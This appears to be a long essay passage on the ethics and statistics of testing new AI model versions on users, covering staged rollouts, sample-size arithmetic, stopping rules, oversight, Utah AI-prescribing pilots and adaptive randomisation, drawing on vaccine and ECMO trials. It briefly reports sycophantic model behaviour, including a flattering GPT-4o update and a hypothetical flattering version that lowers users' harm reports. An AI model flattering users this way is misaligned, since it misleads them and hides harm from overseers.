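The director in the hospital scenario could presumably have used both badges and posters. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that only readers of the experiment story learned that the director had two ways to prevent deaths and was giving each patient just one, for no stated reason. Some of the people who disliked the experiment may have noticed this, in which case their objection wasn't an illusion. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a smaller one remained when Heck and colleagues showed everyone all three options.

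A test can also wrong people in a way that a full release would not. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists six problems that the scholar Stéphane Baele found in experiments on development aid. Two of them, harmful side effects and missing consent, can be just as serious when an organisation introduces a policy for everyone. A third, treating equal people unequally by randomising them, usually arises only in an experiment.

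With AI models, the most likely wrong that testing adds to a full release is deception. Companies normally announce a full release, but a company that silently tests a new model while the menu still displays the old name misleads people about what they are using. Some Codex users suspected OpenAI of this in autumn 2026, though the company had not confirmed it. Participants in *Critical Condition* tolerated some deception in experiments, but that doesn't settle whether it is right to deceive people who might rely on a model's answers. Companies can usually avoid the problem by announcing that a test is under way without revealing who has which version.

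### Releasing a little at a time

The best reason for releasing a model gradually is that any new model may have a serious fault that nobody has found. If the developer gives the model to everyone at once, the fault can affect all of them before anyone notices. A developer that starts with 1% of users can withdraw the model after far fewer people have encountered the fault. This reason holds even if the old and new versions are equally good on average and the developer learns nothing else from the rollout.

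Staged rollouts suit software because developers can quickly reverse a change for everyone who has it, whereas a doctor can't take back a pill that a patient has swallowed. But restoring the old model doesn't help someone who has already taken the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. Reversal may also become harder as the rollout grows, because more people get used to the new version. The complaints about the retirement of GPT-5.6 suggest how attached users can become to a particular model.

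A staged rollout puts fewer people at risk, but each person who gets the model early is as likely to receive a dangerous answer as they would be in a full release. The developer therefore needs good reason to think the version is acceptable for these users before the rollout starts.

The main objection is that developers who can easily reverse a release will be tempted to release earlier. A team that expects to catch faults at the 1% stage has less reason to look for them beforehand, particularly when a competitor is about to launch. Users would then do some of the testing that staff, outside experts or simulations could have done.

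Whether a staged rollout protects users better than a full release after longer testing depends on how many faults the early stages catch. Suppose two more months of testing without users would cut the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 5%. A developer who does this testing and then releases to everyone has a 5% chance of giving all its users a seriously faulty model. A developer who skips it and relies on a small first stage has to catch three-quarters of serious faults at that stage to match that 5%. If the first stage catches only half, the chance of a serious fault reaching everyone is 10%, twice as high as with the slower full release.

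A figure of three-quarters may be realistic for crashes and obviously bizarre answers, which people report within hours. It is much less likely for sycophancy, which many users enjoy. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o even after a small A/B test. Testing without users can also miss problems, as Anthropic's internal testing did with the instruction to keep answers short.

Gradual release doesn't have to make developers careless. A developer who finishes the two months of testing and then starts with a small stage that catches half of the remaining faults would reduce the chance of a serious fault reaching everyone to 2.5%. To avoid rushing, the developer could choose the checks a version must pass first and set a launch date afterward, without skipping any check just because the rollout can be reversed.

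## How many users a staged rollout must expose to find a rare harm

In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. Its trials had shown no statistically significant link with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts that less than a year after the vaccine's introduction, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, and vaccination stopped. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) puts the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 infants. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines*, there were signs of the problem in the trials, but the trials were too small to confirm it.

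The first stage of a rollout can miss a rare harm because it includes too few users. If a new model seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, a stage with 2,000 users has only an 18% chance of containing even one case.

### The rule of three

Suppose the developer would recognise a case if one occurred. If the model harms a share *p* of its users, the chance that *n* users all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one case, that has to fall to 5%:

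(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, the developer must expose about 30,000 users.

If none of *n* users comes to harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/*n*. After a test in which none of 3,000 users is harmed, the true rate could still be nearly 1 in 1,000, which would mean almost 500,000 people harmed on a service with 500 million users.

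Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If 2% of a chatbot's users are in acute distress, a stage with 30,000 users includes about 600 people in distress. If none of the 600 comes to harm, the developer has ruled out only rates above 1 in 200 for that group. To expose 30,000 people in distress, the developer would have to give the new version to 1.5 million users.

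The rule gives a good reason to start small. A stage just large enough to find a given harm will contain about three cases of it, however rare the harm is. A fault that harms 1 user in 100 will probably appear among the first 300 users and harm about three of them. A developer who started with 30,000 users would harm about 300 to find the same fault.

### Telling a new harm from an old one

A single case of harm is informative only if that harm almost never happens with the current model. But people already make mistakes with their medicines after talking to the current model, so the developer has to compare how often this happens among users of the new model and users of the current one.

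Suppose that in a given month the current version leads 1 user in 10,000 into a serious medication error, and the new version leads 2. These rates are illustrative. The usual formula for the number of users in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a test that looks for differences in either direction (a two-sided test). The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The answer is about 235,000 users per arm, nearly eight times what the rule of three requires. On average the control group would have 23 or 24 cases and the other arm 47, so the new version would cause about 24 extra cases during the test. If the developer missed the problem and released the version to 500 million users, it would cause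 about 50,000.

The numbers change a good deal with the size of the increase:

| Cases per 10,000 users with the new version (current version: 1) | Users needed per arm | Extra cases during the test | Extra cases after release to 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16.5 million | 165 | 5,000 |
| 1.5 | 785,000 | 39 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 235,000 | 24 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 16 | 100,000 |

Small increases are very hard to find, even though a 10% rise would still harm thousands of people after a full release.

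Developers usually describe rollout stages as percentages, which can be misleading. On a service with 500 million users, 235,000 people is less than 0.05% of users. A first stage of 1% would expose 5 million people and cause about 500 extra cases, though a much smaller stage would probably have revealed the problem. A company with only 200,000 users could give half of them the new version and still have less than a 50% chance of noticing that the harm had doubled.

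### Twenty-four people against fifty thousand

It seems obviously better to harm 24 extra people than 50,000. If the developer would have released the version to everyone anyway, the test adds no risk for the people in it and may spare nearly everyone else.

But the 24 did not volunteer, and they gain nothing when others avoid the harm. If experts already agree that the new version is worse for people asking about medicines, the developer could protect both the 24 and the 50,000 by keeping the current one. The argument for the test is much stronger when experts honestly disagree and simpler checks have found nothing. Then someone has to use the new version first if anyone is to benefit from a possible improvement, and the developer's duty is to keep the number of people exposed small.

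The figure of 50,000 is also based on the assumption that nobody notices the problem after release. A developer that kept a control group and continued counting would probably find it sooner.

A test that is too small can lead to more harm than it avoids, though. With 80% power, the developer has a one in five chance of missing the doubled rate. If it would release the version to everyone after a miss, the expected number of extra cases from release is a fifth of 50,000, or 10,000. Raising the power to 90% takes about 315,000 users per arm and adds about eight extra cases during the test, but it halves the expected number after release to 5,000. A standard of 80% may suit medical trials in which each additional patient is expensive to recruit, but it makes less sense for a company that can add 80,000 users to an arm by changing a setting.

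### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula assumes that the harm appears while the test is running. If a model makes lonely people more dependent on it, and the effects take two months to show, a two-week test will miss them whether it includes 20,000 users or 20 million. After RotaShield, Merck tested its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, in a trial of about 70,000 infants in 11 countries. Heyse and colleagues report that most RotaShield cases had occurred within a week of a dose. The RotaTeq researchers still monitored each infant for 42 days after every dose, in case the new vaccine acted more slowly, and kept checking for up to a year. An AI developer could likewise leave a small random group on the old version for a few months after everyone else has switched. That group would have to wait for any improvements, so it should be no larger than the comparison requires.

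The formula also assumes that the developer hears about every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Suppose a chatbot company learns of only one medication error in ten. It would then observe rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per 10,000, so it would need about 2.35 million users per arm. By the end of the test, about 235 extra people would have come to harm, and the company would have learned of about 24 of them.

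The problem is worse if users of one version report harm less often than users of the other. Suppose users of the current version report a fifth of their medication errors. A more flattering version doubles the errors but reassures people so well that they report only a tenth. Both arms then produce the same number of reports, and adding users won't reveal the difference. The developer has to ask users what happened. In the RotaTeq trial, staff telephoned or visited families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and they completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A company could ask a random sample from each arm what happened after their conversations. Many people wouldn't answer, but a company that waits for complaints probably learns even less.

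Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code in spring 2026 shows how overlapping changes can make the cause of a problem harder to identify. Three changes led to the complaints. One was a lower default reasoning setting, which lasted until 7 April, and another was a bug that discarded earlier reasoning from 26 March to 10 April, so some people could have had both for nearly two weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

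Averaging over all users makes a bug like that one hard to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bug doubles the rate of failed coding sessions from 10% to 20%, but only in the 5% of sessions that have sat idle for an hour. A developer who compares only those sessions needs about 200 in each arm to detect the change. Across all sessions, the failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%, and detecting that takes about 58,000 per arm. Developers can't check every subgroup without producing false alarms, but they can look first at the sessions a change was meant to affect, which for Anthropic's change were only the idle ones.

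Anthropic acknowledged that the bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product, and that engineers then needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. The company said that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find the faults. One outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals were warning of dangerously degraded code.

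Those customers noticed, but one user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people who run the tool in automated pipelines may not see a drop in quality until several tasks later.

If Anthropic had randomly assigned users to the lower reasoning setting, its other changes would have affected both groups about equally, and the difference between the groups would still have measured the setting's effect. But testing changes separately can miss harms that they cause together. Anthropic found that its instruction to keep answers short hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the model's instructions, so a test of that instruction alone might have found nothing. Developers also need to test the combination that users will get.

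### When to stop

The developer in the medication example shouldn't wait for all 24 extra cases if the danger is clear after ten. A stopping rule sets out in advance when an experiment or rollout must end or be reversed. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers* describes a simple one from a small probiotic trial. The researchers estimated how often healthy people get ill anyway and decided to halt for review if the rate among participants was clearly more than double that. This gave limits such as 24 cases of diarrhoea or 3 of sepsis among 30 people over 56 days, with lower limits for each earlier check. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder for a team to explain away bad results.

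Checking a test's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose two versions are identical and the developer uses a 5% significance threshold. A single check at the end has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. Results fluctuate randomly during any test, so a developer who stops at the first striking result will often stop at a random peak. Researchers who hope to show a benefit therefore usually require stronger evidence at each check, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

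The RotaTeq researchers deliberately made no such correction for harm. Their monitoring board could recommend stopping as soon as the vaccinated infants had significantly more cases than the placebo group by the ordinary standard, however many times it had already looked. Six cases would have been enough if all were in the vaccine group. Using simulations, Heyse and colleagues estimated that a perfectly safe vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering a stop, while one with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% or 91% chance, depending on which official study the pattern was taken from.

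The trial managed this with about 35,000 infants per arm because the researchers knew which illness to look for and when it was most likely to appear. One of their stopping rules covered only the first week after a dose, when very few cases would occur by chance. AI developers seldom know this much about a harm in advance.

To finish successfully, the RotaTeq trial had to trigger no safety alarm, include at least 60,000 infants, and show with 95% confidence that the vaccine multiplied the risk by no more than ten. If there were eight cases in total, at most four could be in the vaccine arm. If the results fell short, the researchers would enrol another 10,000 infants at a time, up to 100,000.

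It makes sense to pause a rollout on weaker evidence than one would require to expand it, because wrongly expanding can do more harm than wrongly pausing. Suppose expanding a harmful version would cause 50,000 extra medication errors, while pausing a good one for two weeks would allow 500 errors that it would have prevented. The developer should then pause whenever the chance that the version is harmful exceeds 500/50,500, or about 1%. It can investigate during the pause and restart if the alarm turns out to be false.

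But a rule that stops too readily also harms people. After RotaShield was withdrawn, new rotavirus vaccines took eight more years of research to reach the market, and by one later estimate rotavirus was killing 215,000 young children a year worldwide. Some of those children might have been better off with a vaccine that had a small risk than with none. If a new model gives much better advice about medicines than the old one, the calculation should include the harm done by delaying it, which might raise the threshold for stopping well above 1%.

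### Who watches the numbers

Companies that run a trial have an interest in its outcome. In the RotaTeq trial, Merck set the stopping boundaries in advance, and a data and safety monitoring board, which follows a trial's results as they come in, checked the cases against those boundaries. Freedman's objection to keeping results from doctors has less force for engineers, who aren't treating anybody. Someone at the company still has to see individual reports and help the people affected.

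An AI developer could set up a standing committee for tests that might seriously affect people's health, safety or livelihood. Most of its members should come from outside the company. The committee would see the number of reported harms in each arm and could order a pause without asking the product team. A company that runs thousands of tests a year couldn't give each one its own committee, but it could use automatic stopping rules for tests of layout and tone.

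Utah has had to decide how much of this oversight a company can do for itself. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The first five months of results relied on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, though Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the fact. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* notes that the board strongly recommended suspending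 the pilot.

### Who should go first

Employees are an obvious choice for the earliest stage because they know the product is unfinished and can report faults directly to the people who built it. But they may find it hard to refuse, and there are too few of them to find rare harms. If 5,000 employees use a new version without harm, the rule of three excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,700. Employees also differ from the public, and they can't test the public product if they are using another build. Anthropic discovered this problem and has promised that more of its staff will use the public build.

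Volunteers can most plausibly be said to have accepted the risk. With enough of them, a developer could look for harms as rare as 1 in 10,000 before involving anyone who hadn't asked to take part, though enthusiasts may not have the same problems as other people. Paying customers are easier to contact and quicker to complain than free users, but they have paid for something that works. Restricting early versions to free users would be worse, because they would bear the risk for everyone else.

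A random sample gives every user the same chance of going first and represents the whole user base. It will also include children and people in crisis, so a developer should use one only after smaller groups have revealed the common faults, and should exclude anyone for whom the version looks inadmissible. The developer should also draw a new sample for each rollout. With 50 rollouts a year and 1% of users in each sample, the average person would then go first about once every two years, whereas reusing the same sample would make those people go first 50 times a year.

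Another prescribing pilot began in Utah on 5 October 2026 with people who had signed up and paid. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review and a price starting at $4.99 a month. Patients of the company Nolla Health answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and its AI can then prescribe a cream or gel for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

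1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

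Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the reviews as daily in the second stage and weekly in the third, but gives the same sequence.

The people who go first in this pilot get the most protection. They have given informed consent, and two doctors can catch a bad prescription before it reaches them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Charging people to take part in a test is unusual, and those who can't afford a dermatologist may feel they have little choice. But they also stand to gain the most if the service works.

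KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, calling the first 100 patients "really critically important", in addition to more than 10,000 cases the company had already tested. A hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes, but if none of them has a serious adverse event, that rules out only rates above about 3%. The result would also reflect the AI and two doctors working together. The second stage is the first real test of the AI prescribing alone, and 500 patients without a serious event would rule out only rates above about 0.6%.

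The pilot's thresholds are probably acceptable for mild acne in adults, since creams and gels rarely do serious damage and the pilot excludes severe cases and pills. They would be far too low for some of the other uses Nolla is considering. KSL reports that the company is exploring birth control, and some contraceptive pills can cause dangerous blood clots, but too rarely to detect in a few hundred patients.

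The third stage might also miss mistakes that patients don't notice, such as a cream that is wrong for their skin but does no obvious harm at first. If the AI wrote 5,000 prescriptions a month and 1 in 1,000 contained such a mistake, a 10% sample would have only about a 40% chance of including any of the five bad ones. Nolla could improve the odds by having physicians review a larger share of the cases where a mistake would matter most.

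## Adaptive randomisation: moving users toward the better-scoring version

A stopping rule takes effect only when the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance. Adaptive randomisation lets a developer act on weaker evidence, by changing the odds of assignment during the experiment so that more new users get whichever version is scoring better so far. Software that does this automatically, to maximise a chosen score, is called a bandit algorithm. The name comes from a gambler who has to find out which slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", pays best while still playing.

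William Thompson proposed adaptive randomisation for medicine in 1933. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, he worried about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment. In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), Robertson, Lee and colleagues believe it was the first adaptive trial design proposed. They note that medical researchers have argued about it ever since and seldom used it, while machine learning engineers have adopted it enthusiastically.

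### Thompson sampling step by step

Engineers call Thompson's method Thompson sampling. With two versions of a chatbot, it works like this:

1. The software holds a belief about each version, in the form of a probability for every approval rate the version might have.
2. It assigns the next user to each version with the probability that the version is the best one. To do this, it draws one plausible approval rate at random from its belief about each version and picks the version with the higher draw.
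3. It observes whether the user approves of the answer.
4. It updates its belief about the version that user received, and goes back to step 2.

Suppose the software starts out regarding every approval rate as equally likely. Version A then gets 50 approvals from 100 users, and version B gets 60 from 100. The belief about A now centres on 50% and the belief about B on 59.8%, each with a standard deviation of just under five points. The probability that B is better is approximately

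P(B better) ≈ Φ((0.598 − 0.500) / √(0.048² + 0.049²)) = Φ(1.42) ≈ 0.92

where Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. The next user therefore has a 92% chance of getting B. If B's true rate is 60% and A's is 50%, about 92 of the next 100 users will get B, and its share will then rise to about 95%.

Thompson used the same calculation that made the doctor with two patients willing to bet at five to one on treatment A. Thompson's method would have given the third patient a five in six chance of receiving A.

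### Fewer people on the worse version

An even split would give version A to 500 of the next 1,000 users. At odds of 92 to 8 in B's favour, only about 80 would get it, and fewer if B's share keeps rising. London calls the principle behind this advantage "rational expectation". It holds that it is rational for participants to prefer the design that gives them a better chance of receiving what turns out to be the superior option.

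The statistician Richard Royall thought adaptive randomisation didn't go far enough. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, by Julius Sim, quotes his argument that a doctor with enough evidence to lower the next patient's odds of getting the worse treatment should give that patient the better one "not just with high probability, but with certainty".

The usual reason for still giving a few people A is that it might be the better version even though it is behind. If the developer always picked the leading version, an unlucky start could permanently rule out the better one. But this mostly benefits later users, while those who get A now are getting the version that is probably worse, based on the results so far. Thompson's method reduces this conflict between present and future users but doesn't remove it.

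### Saxman's objections

Scott Saxman, a clinical researcher, argued in 2015 that adaptive randomisation violates equipoise. In passages that London quotes, Saxman grants that such a trial may begin in equipoise, but holds that "equipoise is disturbed as soon as data are available" and the odds of assignment change. In his view, the changed odds show that there is no longer uncertainty about which treatment is better, yet people are still assigned to the less favoured one.

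Saxman also thinks the design is unfair, because "patients who enter the study early bear more of the risk and burdens". In the chatbot example, the first 200 users had an even chance of getting A, and the next user has an 8% chance only because they arrived later.

Sim finds a different problem late in the trial, when the few participants still assigned the worse-performing treatment get it despite strong evidence against it. People who know that the odds of getting the better-performing treatment improve over time could wait to enrol, but someone has to enrol first, and the sickest patients often can't wait.

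The complaint that adaptive randomisation is unfair to early participants seems weaker than it first appears. In an ordinary trial, they and everyone after them would have had even odds of getting the better version. Adaptive randomisation improves the odds for later participants, and removing that improvement would not help the early ones. Sim considers a similar defence, that the same rule applies to everyone given the evidence at the time, but remains uneasy because the researchers have chosen how the benefits are distributed.

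Chatbot users can't choose when to enter a test they don't know about, and the people who use a product most are the most likely to be using it during a test's first hour. A company that started a new adaptive test every week could therefore put its heaviest users in the early, riskier part of nearly every test. It could avoid this by choosing the early users at random from the whole user base.

### London's reply

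London thinks Saxman wrongly treats the odds of assignment as someone's opinion. If the trial were a single agent whose confidence in A had fallen to 8%, giving anyone A would look wrong. But clinical equipoise concerns disagreement among experts, and it holds as long as some responsible experts would still recommend each option.

London also interprets the odds of being assigned each treatment in an adaptive trial as the chance that a patient would meet a doctor who favours it. In his hypothetical health system, some doctors favour treatment A, some B and some C, and patients see a doctor at random. When new evidence supports A, some of the doctors who preferred B or C change their minds, while others, who started with different views about the disease, need more persuading. The group that favours A grows and the others shrink, so the odds shift toward A.

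Stopping the trial at the first sign of a trend wouldn't protect patients in this system, because doctors who still favour B or C would keep prescribing them. If the trial continues with shifting odds, patients get treatments that some competent doctor would have given them anyway, and their chance of getting the one that proves best increases over time. London concludes that the trial can satisfy rational expectation without giving anyone an inadmissible option.

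The reply rebuts the claim that unequal odds are wrong in themselves. Sim finds this persuasive but asks what reason the reply gives for changing the odds. If any odds over admissible treatments are acceptable, so is an even split, and equipoise gives no reason to prefer one over the other. To justify the change, London has to rely on rational expectation, which depends on whether adaptive designs actually give people better chances.

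Thompson sampling also doesn't automatically produce the odds that London describes. The 92% in the example is the confidence of one imaginary observer who started with no opinion. An expert who had already seen 180 of 300 users approve of A and 150 of 300 approve of B would still be about 92% sure that A was better. London says that a trial's design should reflect the views of sceptics as well as enthusiasts, but a company that installs a standard bandit algorithm has usually consulted neither group.

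Begg, a commentator, called adaptive randomisation "explicitly unethical". *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), which London co-wrote, replies with essentially London's argument.

### The weather in Beijing

One objection to London's model is that the experts can still be treated as a single agent. One can average the doctors' opinions, weighting each group by its size, and treat the result as the medical community's own view. As more doctors join the group that favours A, that view favours A as soon as the groups are unequal in size. London credits the objection to the statistician Leonard Savage, who attributed it to someone called Woodbury.

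London answers that an average of experts can behave as no sensible expert would. In his example, the temperature in Beijing affects the choice of treatment for a patient in New York. Invented numbers show how this can happen. One expert thinks there is a 90% chance that treatment A is better than B and a 90% chance that it is hot in Beijing today. Another puts the chances at 20% and 10%. Neither sees any connection between the two questions. An agent that averages their opinions gives A a 55% chance of being better, so it recommends A. If it then learns that Beijing is cold, it trusts the second expert more on both questions, so the chance for A drops to 27% and it recommends B.

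This problem affects simple averages. London acknowledges in a note that combining opinions by multiplying them instead of adding them avoids it, so a critic could combine the experts' opinions that way and raise the objection again.

London's other answers don't depend on the arithmetic. Even if the pooled view leans towards A, no individual doctor has to follow it, since each already knew that well-informed colleagues disagreed. A trial that stopped at that point would stop long before the remaining supporters of B changed what they prescribe. He also thinks a community that converges too fast is more likely to settle on a wrong answer because of a chance result, so it is good for some experts to keep disagreeing for a while.

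These answers suit medicine, where the experts exist independently of the trial. A bandit algorithm on a company's servers is much closer to the single agent Saxman had in mind, with one starting belief and one score. If nobody outside the software would still recommend the lower-scoring version, London's defence doesn't apply, though this hardly matters when the choice is between two table formats.

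### What uneven odds cost

Whether adaptive designs help participants is partly a statistical question. Uneven allocation requires more people to reach an equally precise answer. A 92-to-8 split needs about 3,400 users to match the precision of an even split with 1,000. In *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, Hey and Kimmelman (2015) describe equal allocation as the most efficient scheme and argue that the supposed ethical advantages of adaptive allocation don't hold up in trials with two arms.

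Sim warns that more people in total may get the worse treatment because of the extra participants. That wouldn't happen at a fixed split of 92 to 8, since 8% of 3,400 is 272, which is fewer than 500. But Thompson's odds aren't fixed, and they can shift toward the worse treatment.

Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, simulated adaptive randomisation 10,000 times for trials of up to 200 patients, in which treatment A worked for 25% and B for 35%. Thompson's method gave B to 66 more patients than A on average. But in 14% of the simulated trials, it gave the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. A few early failures had made B look bad, and the method then assigned too few people to B to correct the mistake. Randomising the first 20 patients evenly reduced the share of trials with this problem to about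 8%. Versions that keep the odds closer to even reduced it to as little as 3%, though the average advantage then fell from 66 patients to 21.

Changes over time can also make equally good versions look different. When Thall and colleagues let both success rates climb steadily during the trial, the chance of declaring a winner between two equally good treatments doubled from 18% to 36%. A chatbot company could easily run into the same problem. Suppose two identical versions each please 50% of users in the first week, with 500 users apiece. B happens to be slightly ahead, so in the second week 900 of the 1,000 new users get it. That week a holiday puts everyone in a better mood, and approval of both versions rises to 60%. Over the two weeks, B has pleased 56.4% of its users and A only 51.7%, which is just enough to count as statistically significant. The developer could avoid this error by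 comparing the versions within each week.

The defenders reply that critics keep testing one kind of adaptive randomisation and condemning all of them. In 2011, Korn and Freidlin simulated a modified form of Thompson's method and concluded that it had little or no benefit for patients. Three statisticians wrote a response but missed the journal's four-week deadline, and it finally appeared 15 years later in Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *A historical note*. They compared designs at equal power, adjusting the size of each trial until it had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These are their results for treatments that succeed in 20% and 35% of patients, with the number on the worse treatment worked out from their figures:

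| Way of assigning patients | Patients needed | Patients on the worse treatment | Expected treatment failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 219 | 110 | 159 |
| Fixed odds of 2 to 1 for the better treatment | 240 | 80 | 168 |
| Modified Thompson method | 218 | 69 | 152 |
| Hu and Zhang's adaptive method | 210 | 90 | 150 |

Hu and Zhang's method needed nine fewer patients than an even split and led to nine fewer failures. This is possible because a success rate near 50% produces noisier results than one near 0% or 100%, so the most informative split puts more people in the noisier arm. Here, that is also the better arm. With success rates of 70% and 90%, the worse arm is noisier, and the most informative split would give it about 60% of patients. For approval rates of 50% and 60%, the most informative split is almost exactly even.

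The failure counts make the 2 to 1 design look worse than it is, because it includes 21 more patients than the even split, and those people would still have been ill outside the trial. If all 21 had received the better treatment elsewhere, it would still have failed for about 14 of them, bringing the even split's total to about 173 failures among the same 240 people. A company with a fixed number of users should likewise count what happens to all of them, including those outside the test. The modified Thompson method may look better than it is, because ordinary statistical tests can produce too many false alarms with methods of this kind, according to a commentary in the same article.

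Experience from real trials is encouraging but limited. An editorial by Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), also titled *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describes a review of 65 adaptive trials. The review found a 22% reduction in the number of patients required, but also that 71% of the trials didn't clearly explain their statistics. Another review counted 39 completed or ongoing trials, some of which provided key evidence for approving drugs, including lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease.

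Adaptive odds seem to work best when a trial has several arms and results come in quickly. With ten candidate versions, an even split gives 90% of users something other than the best one, so dropping the weaker versions early could benefit many users. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, add that researchers may have good reason to avoid adaptive designs when results are likely to drift over time. They want researchers to justify either choice instead of treating an even split as the default. In a chatbot test, quick ratings favour adaptive odds, but having only two versions and users whose habits change from week to week counts against them.

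### Twelve newborns in Michigan

Some doctors still distrust adaptive designs because of a 1985 trial in newborn babies with a lung condition that left too little oxygen in their blood. The babies could be treated with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine draws blood from a vein, adds oxygen and returns it to the body. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, recounts that hospitals were reporting survival rates above 80% with ECMO among babies who doctors believed had at most a 20% chance of surviving without it.

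Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted a comparison group, but they didn't want to keep assigning half the babies to a treatment that seemed to be failing. They assigned treatments as if drawing balls from an urn that began with one ball for each treatment. They put each ball back after drawing it, and added another ball for the same treatment if the baby survived, or for the other treatment if the baby died.

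The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second had a one in three chance of conventional treatment, got it, and died. The chance of drawing ECMO was then three in four, and it rose with every survivor. The next eight babies all got ECMO and lived, and so did two more whom the team treated after reaching its planned total of ten. If ECMO never failed, the chance of eight ECMO draws in a row was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11, or 27%, so such a lopsided result was not unusual.

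All 11 babies on ECMO lived, and the only baby on conventional treatment died. Critics pointed out that this baby was the sickest in the study. If the treatments were equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die regardless, there was a one in 12 chance that it would be the baby on conventional treatment. Alongside the trial, the journal published a report from another hospital where all 15 babies survived with a modified form of ordinary ventilation.

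Ware and his medical colleagues in Boston decided that the evidence didn't justify routine use of ECMO, which could cause bleeding in the brain. But 11 of the 13 babies with severe disease at two Harvard hospitals in 1982 and 1983 had died, so the team too had doubts about an ordinary trial. From February 1986 they assigned babies evenly between the two treatments until four babies on one treatment had died, and then gave every later baby the other. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. Another 20 babies then got ECMO, and 19 survived.

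In *Comment*, a response to Ware, Berry complained that some statisticians and doctors refuse to believe a treatment works until a randomised trial has shown it, and he compared such trials to the emperor's new clothes. On that view, the four babies died for evidence that nobody should have needed.

But six of the ten babies on conventional treatment survived, when the hospitals' records had suggested that only one or two would. Either ordinary care had improved or the new patients were less ill. ECMO still had the higher survival rate, but by much less than the earlier figures implied, and only a control group could show that. The Michigan trial limited the risk to its own participants but did badly on Freedman's second condition, because it couldn't settle the dispute. Other babies then had to take part in a second trial. With only 12 babies, an even split might not have settled it either.

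The Michigan team also asked for consent only from parents whose babies had been assigned to ECMO. They wanted to spare the other parents a frightening discussion of surgery that their child wouldn't get. Like chatbot users in a control group, the parents of the baby who died didn't know that an alternative was available.

### When the score misses the harm

When a company uses adaptive randomisation to test a chatbot, the odds of a user getting each version usually depend on whatever the company can measure within minutes, whereas the odds in the ECMO trial at least depended on the outcome everyone cared about.

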